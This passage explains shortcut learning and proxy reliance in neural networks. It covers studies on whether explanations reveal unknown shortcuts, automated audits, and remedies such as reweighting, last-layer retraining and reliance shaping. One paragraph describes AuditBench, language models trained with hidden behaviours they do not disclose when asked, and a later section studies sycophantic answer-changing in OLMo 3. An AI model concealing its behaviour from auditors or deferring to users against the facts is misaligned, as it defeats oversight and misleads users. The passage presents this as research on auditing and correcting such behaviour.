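The separation can also fail when features are correlated, which is the situation where a proxy arises. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on artificial activations built from known features, and traced faults in the results to a wrong setting for how many features can be active at once. When one true feature was positively correlated with four others, part of it appeared in the directions the autoencoder learned for those four, but this mixing did not occur without the correlation. If cows and grass usually appear together, a direction that looks like grass may contain part of the cow feature, and removing it would exaggerate the network's reliance on grass.

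### Can explanations reveal a shortcut nobody suspects?

An engineer who suspects that a network relies on a hospital tag can add the tag to some images and check whether the output changes. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether explanations help an engineer who has no such suspicion. They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. To create a shortcut, they added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the images of one class.

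A behavioural test confirmed which networks had learned the shortcut by measuring how often adding the tag to an image from another class made the network choose the tagged class. Networks that did so more than 85 per cent of the time counted as reliant, and those that did so less than 10 per cent of the time for every class and every added signal counted as normal.

Attribution maps usually highlighted the tag for the reliant networks, but they often did so for normal networks too. The researchers scored each map by its similarity to an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, where 1 is a perfect match and above 0.75 is high. For the dog photographs, the four attribution methods averaged 0.71 to 0.88 for the reliant network and 0.73 to 0.81 for the normal one, so an engineer could easily have mistaken a network that ignored the tag for one that relied on it. The difference was clearer for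 the hand X-rays, at 0.65 to 0.81 for the reliant network and 0.46 to 0.61 for the normal one. TCAV gave fewer false alarms and detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them specifically, but it did not detect the blur.

The researchers also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a network that classified dog breeds. About half of them had trained a machine-learning model before. Only some received a warning about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings for a network that relied on a shortcut.

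| Explanation shown | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Attribution maps | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |

Explanations made people more cautious, but only TCAV led them to reject the network, and only when they had been warned. Without a warning, the influential training images did not help people tell the networks apart, because a normal network also received a median rating of 3.

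*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, proposes a common score for different kinds of explanation when the shortcut is unknown, and concludes that some may be effective. Some of Adebayo and colleagues' figures are consistent with this. On hand X-rays without the tag, maps from networks that relied on the tag and maps from normal networks had a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the four methods, so the maps may contain some trace of the shortcut. But an engineer usually has only the one network, without a normal version to compare it with. At least for images, explanations seem more useful for checking whether a network relies on a suspected visible feature than for showing that it has no shortcuts.

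### Automated audits

Researchers have tried to automate the search for possible proxies. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) tested an automated search on classifiers of applause, dogs, birds, cars and liquids. For each sound, they trained one classifier on clips that also contained a second sound, such as laughter with the applause, and another on clips without it. Four of the five classifiers trained with a second sound came to rely on it. For liquids, the second sound was women's speech, and average accuracy fell from 85 to 58 per cent when the test clips no longer contained it.

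The audit program silences parts of a clip to find which ones affect the classifier's output, then keeps the most important tenth. Six audio models describe what remains, and a language model looks for descriptions that recur across 30 clips. The program reports a description if at least three of the six models agree on it.

The program clearly named three of the four learned shortcuts: laughter, male speech and speaking. For birds recorded with wind, it reported only a "continuous sound". It did not name the second sound for any of the six classifiers that had not learned to rely on one, so there were no false alarms by that measure. The measure is generous, though, because it ignores other wrong reports. For the applause classifier trained without laughter, the program also reported a "beep" and an "explosion". The researchers believe that the beep was music cut short and that the explosion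 was applause the audio models had misidentified. Someone who didn't know the data as well might have spent time investigating both.

An auditing agent can also design its own experiments. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, built one on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent guesses which attribute an image model depends on, then generates or edits images to test the guess. When it reaches a conclusion, it creates new images that the model should score high if the conclusion is right, and others that the model should score low. If the scores do not differ enough, the agent starts another round. It usually finished within two to four rounds.

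The researchers tested the agent on 130 image models built to depend on a known attribute. When these dependencies were strong, a language model given the right answer chose the agent's description over those from three simpler methods in about 60 per cent of comparisons, where 50 would mean no preference. The researchers also built ten models with two dependencies each. When a model required both attributes, such as a wooden bench and a beach, the agent found both in four cases out of five. When either attribute was enough, it found both in only one case out of five, probably because it stopped after finding one. A designer who removes a shortcut that the agent reports should therefore run the agent again.

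The agent also examined two widely used networks. It reported that CLIP uses classroom backgrounds to recognise teachers and that YOLOv8, an object detector, uses pedestrian crossings to recognise pedestrians. Both claims are plausible and consistent with the networks' scores on new images. But the 130 test models do not show how often such claims are wrong, because every model had a dependency to find and the agent was instructed to look for biases. Li and colleagues also warn that the agent's expectations may limit which attributes it considers, and that its image generator may handle rare subjects badly.

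For language models, *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as excessive deference to the user, which the models do not disclose when asked. An investigating agent did best with tools that only send prompts and read the answers, although tools that examine activations sometimes helped. Models that learned their behaviour from artificial documents were easier to audit than those that learned it from demonstrations. Success at finding one kind of planted behaviour may therefore be weak evidence that a method can find shortcuts a network learns by itself.

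Designers can test what these audits find, so no audit has to be reliable enough to settle the question alone. If an audit indicates that an applause classifier responds to a beep, designers can add the beep to clips without applause, remove it from clips with applause, and see whether the classifier's outputs change.

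## How can a network's reliance on a proxy be reduced?

Once a test confirms that a network relies on a proxy, its designers can change the data, the inputs or the training procedure. Starting with the data makes sense, because a network trained on a wrong label tends to reproduce the error whatever the training procedure.

### Correcting the label

If a closer measurement of the target exists, designers can train the network on it, as the maker of the care-management algorithm did when it added chronic conditions to its cost label. The closer measurement usually covers only a few cases, but designers can use those to correct the proxy labels for the rest.

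In the exam example, coaching raises an applicant's mark by 0.5 without improving understanding. Suppose the college gives 100 randomly chosen coached applicants an oral examination, which we treat as an exact measure of understanding. The average gap between their marks and their oral results estimates the boost from coaching. Luck in the marks has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the estimate will typically be wrong by about 0.5/√100, or 0.05. The college subtracts the estimate from every coached applicant's mark and retrains the network. The remaining bias adds about 0.0025 to the mean squared error among coached applicants, compared with 0.25 before. This corrects only the error the college thought to measure, so any other influence on marks remains.

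When labels are categories, people can relabel some cases by hand. In the earlier example of a program that mislabels half the essays by second-language students, relabelling 1,000 of 10,000 essays at random would correct about 50 labels, while relabelling the 1,000 second-language essays would correct all 500. The college still needs a random sample first to find out where the errors are.

### Combining proxies with different errors

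Averaging several proxies reduces only the errors that they do not share. If each exam has an error variance of s that is its own and c that it shares with the others, the average of k exams has an error variance of

c + s/k.

Suppose 0.10 of the exam's error variance of 0.25 is shared, perhaps because every exam rewards fast writing. Averaging four exams reduces the variance to 0.14, and a fifth reduces it to 0.13, but adding more exams can never reduce it below 0.10. Replacing the fifth exam with coursework whose error is equally large but unrelated to writing speed would reduce it to 0.10. Designers should therefore look for proxies whose errors have different causes, such as a research survey alongside catches, even if each new proxy is no more accurate than those they have. Cases where the proxies disagree are also good candidates for a reference measurement.

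### Adding cases in which the proxy is wrong

When a network relies on a shortcut, the data may contain too few exceptions to it. If grass gives the right answer in 9,500 of 10,000 photographs, designers would need to add 9,000 exceptions before grass carried no information about the answer. Few teams can photograph that many cows on beaches, so designers often create exceptions by editing existing examples.

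Tanaka and colleagues did this in their study of search algorithms. For each of the 2,400 training problems, they added a copy with stretched heights and ran the algorithms again to obtain its label. They then tested the model on problems stretched with other kinds of curve. For the two algorithms that use only the order of the heights, R² on these problems rose from no more than 0.28 to 0.58. Adding the same number of new, unstretched problems left R² at 0.27 or less, so the improvement came from the stretched copies, not the larger training set.

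### Removing or transforming an input

Deleting a proxy input works only if the network cannot reconstruct it from the other inputs. If the college deletes the coaching field but keeps the postcode, the network can still add the average coaching boost for each area. That boost is 0.40 where 80 per cent of applicants have had coaching and 0.10 where 20 per cent have. An uncoached applicant from an area where coaching is common then gets credit for coaching she never had. If the network also has other inputs related to coaching, such as the school or the style of the personal statement, it may recover the deleted field almost exactly. Designers can check for this by training a second model to predict the deleted input from the remaining ones. The X-ray images would have failed this check even without the metal token.

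Sometimes it is better to keep the coaching field during training and then set it to the same value for everyone when the network is used. The network can then attribute the boost to coaching instead of to the postcode, and the college removes the boost by entering "no coaching" for every applicant.

Designers can also transform an input so that it keeps the useful information and loses the rest. Tanaka and colleagues replaced the heights in each problem with their ranks before computing the features. Heights of 0, 0.1 and 1 and the stretched heights of 0, 0.9 and 1 both become 0, 0.5 and 1, so stretching no longer changes the model's input. The transformed features have to replace the original ones. When the researchers supplied both sets, R² on stretched problems was at most 0.25, because the model kept using the features that stretching changes.

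### The cost in ordinary accuracy

A shortcut helps a network on cases like its training data, so removing the shortcut usually lowers the network's score on them. The table compares the remedies for the two algorithms that use only order. The last row comes from the test with other kinds of curve, so its final figure is not exactly comparable with the others.

| Remedy | R² on ordinary problems | R² on stretched problems |
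|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Delete the 23 features that stretching changes | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Compute all features from ranks | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Add stretched training problems | 0.74 to 0.79 | 0.58 |

Deletion costs the most because the 23 features also contained valid information, much of which the ranks preserve.

Accuracy on ordinary problems fell more when the remedy did not suit the task. Two algorithms use the heights themselves, so ranks discard information that affects the right answer. Adding stretched problems to a rank-based model of these algorithms lowered its R² on ordinary problems by 0.31, from 0.63 to 0.33 after rounding. Its R² on stretched problems rose from −1.05 to only 0.12.

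Whether reducing reliance on a proxy is worth some loss of accuracy depends on how often the proxy will fail. Suppose grass gives the right answer in 95 per cent of the training photographs and the animal's outline in 90 per cent. A network that relies on grass scores 95 per cent on similar photographs, but 50 per cent in a place where cows and other animals are equally likely to stand on grass. A network that relies on the outline scores 90 per cent in both. The outline is the better choice if more than about one photograph in nine comes from the new place, or an even smaller share if mistakes there are more serious.

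### Giving rare groups more weight

If the data contain some exceptions, designers can give them more weight in training. They divide the cases into groups by label and proxy, such as cows on grass, cows elsewhere, other animals on grass and other animals elsewhere. Suppose a network's average loss is 0.1 in each of the two common groups and 2 in each of the two rare ones, which make up 5 per cent of the photographs. The ordinary training loss is 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 2, or about 0.2, and doing better on the exceptions can lower it by at most 0.1. If the four groups are weighted equally, the loss is 1.05, and each exception counts 19 times as much as an ordinary photograph.

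Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues applied to neural networks in 2020, concentrates on whichever group is doing worst. It minimises

max R_g,

where R_g is the average loss in group g and the maximum is over all groups. Researchers judge such methods by worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in the group where it is lowest. Group DRO needs a group label for every training case, so somebody has to record the background of every photograph.

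### Retraining the last layer

A cheaper method takes advantage of the difference between encoding and reliance. A network that relies on grass may still encode the animal's shape, and its last layer may simply give shape too little weight. In deep feature reweighting, designers train the network normally, freeze everything except the last layer, and refit that layer on a held-out set with equal numbers from each group. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProME*, write a version of the objective that weights the groups instead of discarding cases:

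average over groups of R_g(h) + γ‖h‖²,

where h is the new last layer and the second term penalises large weights. Only the held-out set needs group labels.

Earlier studies had found that retraining the last layer helped even without balanced groups, which was puzzling. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tested this on two image collections and two text collections, varying the ratio of rare to common cases from 0.05 to 1 separately for the original training and the retraining. Retraining gave significant gains only when the held-out retraining set was better balanced than the original training set. Worst-group accuracy after retraining also closely followed that of ordinary training on data with the same ratio, with a correlation above 0.9 on two of the collections. The balance of the data therefore explains most of the benefit,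 and retraining the last layer is mainly a way to use a small balanced set with little compute.

Some methods are designed to balance groups of cases without group labels. Automatic feature reweighting gives each held-out case a weight proportional to e^(−γp), where p is the probability that the original network assigned to the recorded label and γ controls how much the weights vary. With γ at 4, a case with a p of 0.10 counts 30 times as much as one with a p of 0.95, before adjusting for class size. Cases that contradict the shortcut tend to have a low p, but so do cases with wrong labels, so the method can also amplify labelling errors.

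*ProME* infers two groups of training examples, based on how strongly the network's activations support the recorded label. It penalises differences in loss between the groups, then retrains the last layer for several saved versions of the network and keeps the best. Its worst-group accuracy was 93.1 per cent on Waterbirds, 89.3 per cent on the CelebA face photos and 78.7 per cent on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not. These figures average 87.0 per cent, compared with 83.9 per cent for the best earlier method with the same access to group labels. However, Wang and colleagues took the earlier results from publications that used different procedures.

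Controlled comparisons suggest that much of the improvement comes from the balanced refitting of the last layer. Before refitting, inferring the groups from the network being trained, instead of from a separate network, raised worst-group accuracy from 69.0 to 78.9 per cent. That advantage disappeared after refitting, when the two versions scored 90.6 and 90.3 per cent.

| Method | What it minimises | Where it needs group labels |
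|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Average loss in the worst group | Every training case |
| Deep feature reweighting | Loss on balanced groups, by changing only the last layer | A held-out set |
| Automatic feature reweighting | Loss weighted towards cases the network got wrong, by changing only the last layer | Validation cases, to choose settings |
| *ProME* | Loss in two inferred groups and the difference between them, then loss on balanced groups | A held-out set |

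None of these methods can help if the data contain no exceptions at all, because an empty group has no loss to weight.

### Training with explanations

Designers can instead indicate which part of each input the network should use. Explanation-guided training adds a second term to the loss,

prediction loss + λ × explanation loss,

where λ sets the strength of the guidance. In the classic form, the explanation loss is large when an attribution map highlights anything outside an area that a person has marked. Another form uses the marked areas to edit the training images, for example by showing the network the object alone.

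Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, compared the two forms on small pictures of clothing pasted onto photographic backgrounds. The shortcut was a coloured square in the corner, the type of background or a tint over the whole image. They tested the networks on pictures in which the shortcut no longer indicated the class. Training on the object alone raised accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points on average. It helped most with the square and with strongly predictive backgrounds, because masking removes them and leaves the object intact. It helped less with the tint, which also covers the object.

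Penalising the attribution maps raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points on average, although it increased the share of attribution on the object by up to 14 points. The maps had become a proxy for what the network relied on, and training improved the proxy much more than the network's behaviour. Several of the gains came with lower accuracy on pictures that still had the shortcut. The gains are also somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose λ by accuracy on the same type of test they reported and had exact outlines of every object.

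### Penalising reliance inside the network

A newer method, reliance shaping, applies the penalty to a concept in the network's activations instead of to an area of the image. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, minimise

L = R + λ × average of ν(z, v)².

R is the ordinary task loss, z is the list of activations at a chosen layer, and v is the direction of the unwanted concept. The attribution ν measures how much the output s depends on that concept. In its simplest form, it is the slope of the output along that direction, ∇s(z) · v. Another form multiplies this slope by v · z, the amount of the concept in the given input. Squaring ν penalises reliance whether the concept raises or lowers the output, and λ again sets the strength of the penalty.

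In the two-weight cow detector, if v is the grass direction, the slope is w_grass and the penalty is λw_grass². With λ at 1, when the margin reaches 3, grass contributes about 0.2 and shape contributes 2.8. Without the penalty, grass contributed 2.7. The penalty raises the probability of the right answer for a cow on a neutral background from 57 to 94 per cent. It works even when grass and cows always appear together in the training data, provided that the designers can find v.

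To find a concept's direction in the network's activations, Fel and colleagues subtract the average activations for inputs without the concept from the average for inputs with it. In their version of Waterbirds, the background matched the bird in all 2,066 training images, so they computed the direction from 64 other birds, each shown on both land and water. Worst-group accuracy rose from 51.6 per cent with ordinary training to between 93 and 97.7 per cent, depending on the form of ν. When the rest of the network was frozen, the choice of direction mattered more than the form of ν. Accuracy was about 90 per cent with the difference in averages and about 80 per cent with the direction from a probe. The probe's direction may detect the background well without matching how the activations move when the background changes.

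In the second test, which used chest X-rays, all 576 training patients with a collapsed lung had a chest drain and none of the 576 others did. A sparse autoencoder split the activations of an X-ray network into features, and an agent built on Claude Opus 5.5 scored the 120 that best separated the two classes. One version of the agent looked for tubes. Another looked for any cue that was not evidence of disease, and it also picked out electrode leads, text and image borders. Worst-group accuracy was 33.3 per cent with ordinary training and 56.0 per cent with balanced data. Reliance shaping with the features the agents picked out matched or exceeded the balanced figure in several cases.

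The procedure still depended on drain labels, although the agents never saw them. The researchers computed the directions from 600 images balanced by drain and disease, and they chose the settings by worst-group accuracy on labelled patients. Each test group had only 25 patients, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by four percentage points. The detector was right for 56 per cent of patients in its worst group, which is far from good enough for hospital use.

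The third test measured a language model's tendency to agree with the user by counting how often it changed its answer to a factual multiple-choice question after the user said the answer was wrong. In OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion weights, this rate rose during training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Yet a language-model judge found excessive agreement in fewer than 1 per cent of the examples, and more often in the rejected answers than in the preferred ones. Removing 30,000 suspicious pairs helped only slightly. Reliance shaping kept the rate close to its level before this training while preserving the gains on other benchmarks, and it also worked in models with 13 and 32 billion weights. Only the form that multiplies the slope by the amount of the concept worked well, and some other forms failed.

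Fel and colleagues caution that training may re-encode a penalised concept where the penalty no longer applies. All these results come from Goodfire, the company that developed the method.

### Why a wrong label survives better training

Every training method described here still uses a loss that compares the output with the recorded label. Group DRO would make a network predict medical spending about as well for Black patients as for white patients, but the network would still underestimate Black patients' needs. Worst-group accuracy would not reveal the problem, because it is also measured against the recorded label.

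Reliance shaping can correct for an error in the label, but only if somebody has already identified the error. Suppose half the college's applicants have been coached, coaching is unrelated to the other inputs, and it raises scores by 0.5. A penalty that stops the network from using coaching makes it add 0.25 to every applicant's predicted score, rather than 0.5 to the coached applicants' scores. This halves the mean squared error due to coaching, from 0.125 to 0.0625, if coaching does nothing for understanding, but increases it from zero to 0.0625 if coaching raises understanding by the full 0.5. The college therefore has to find out how coaching affects understanding before it can decide whether to use the penalty.
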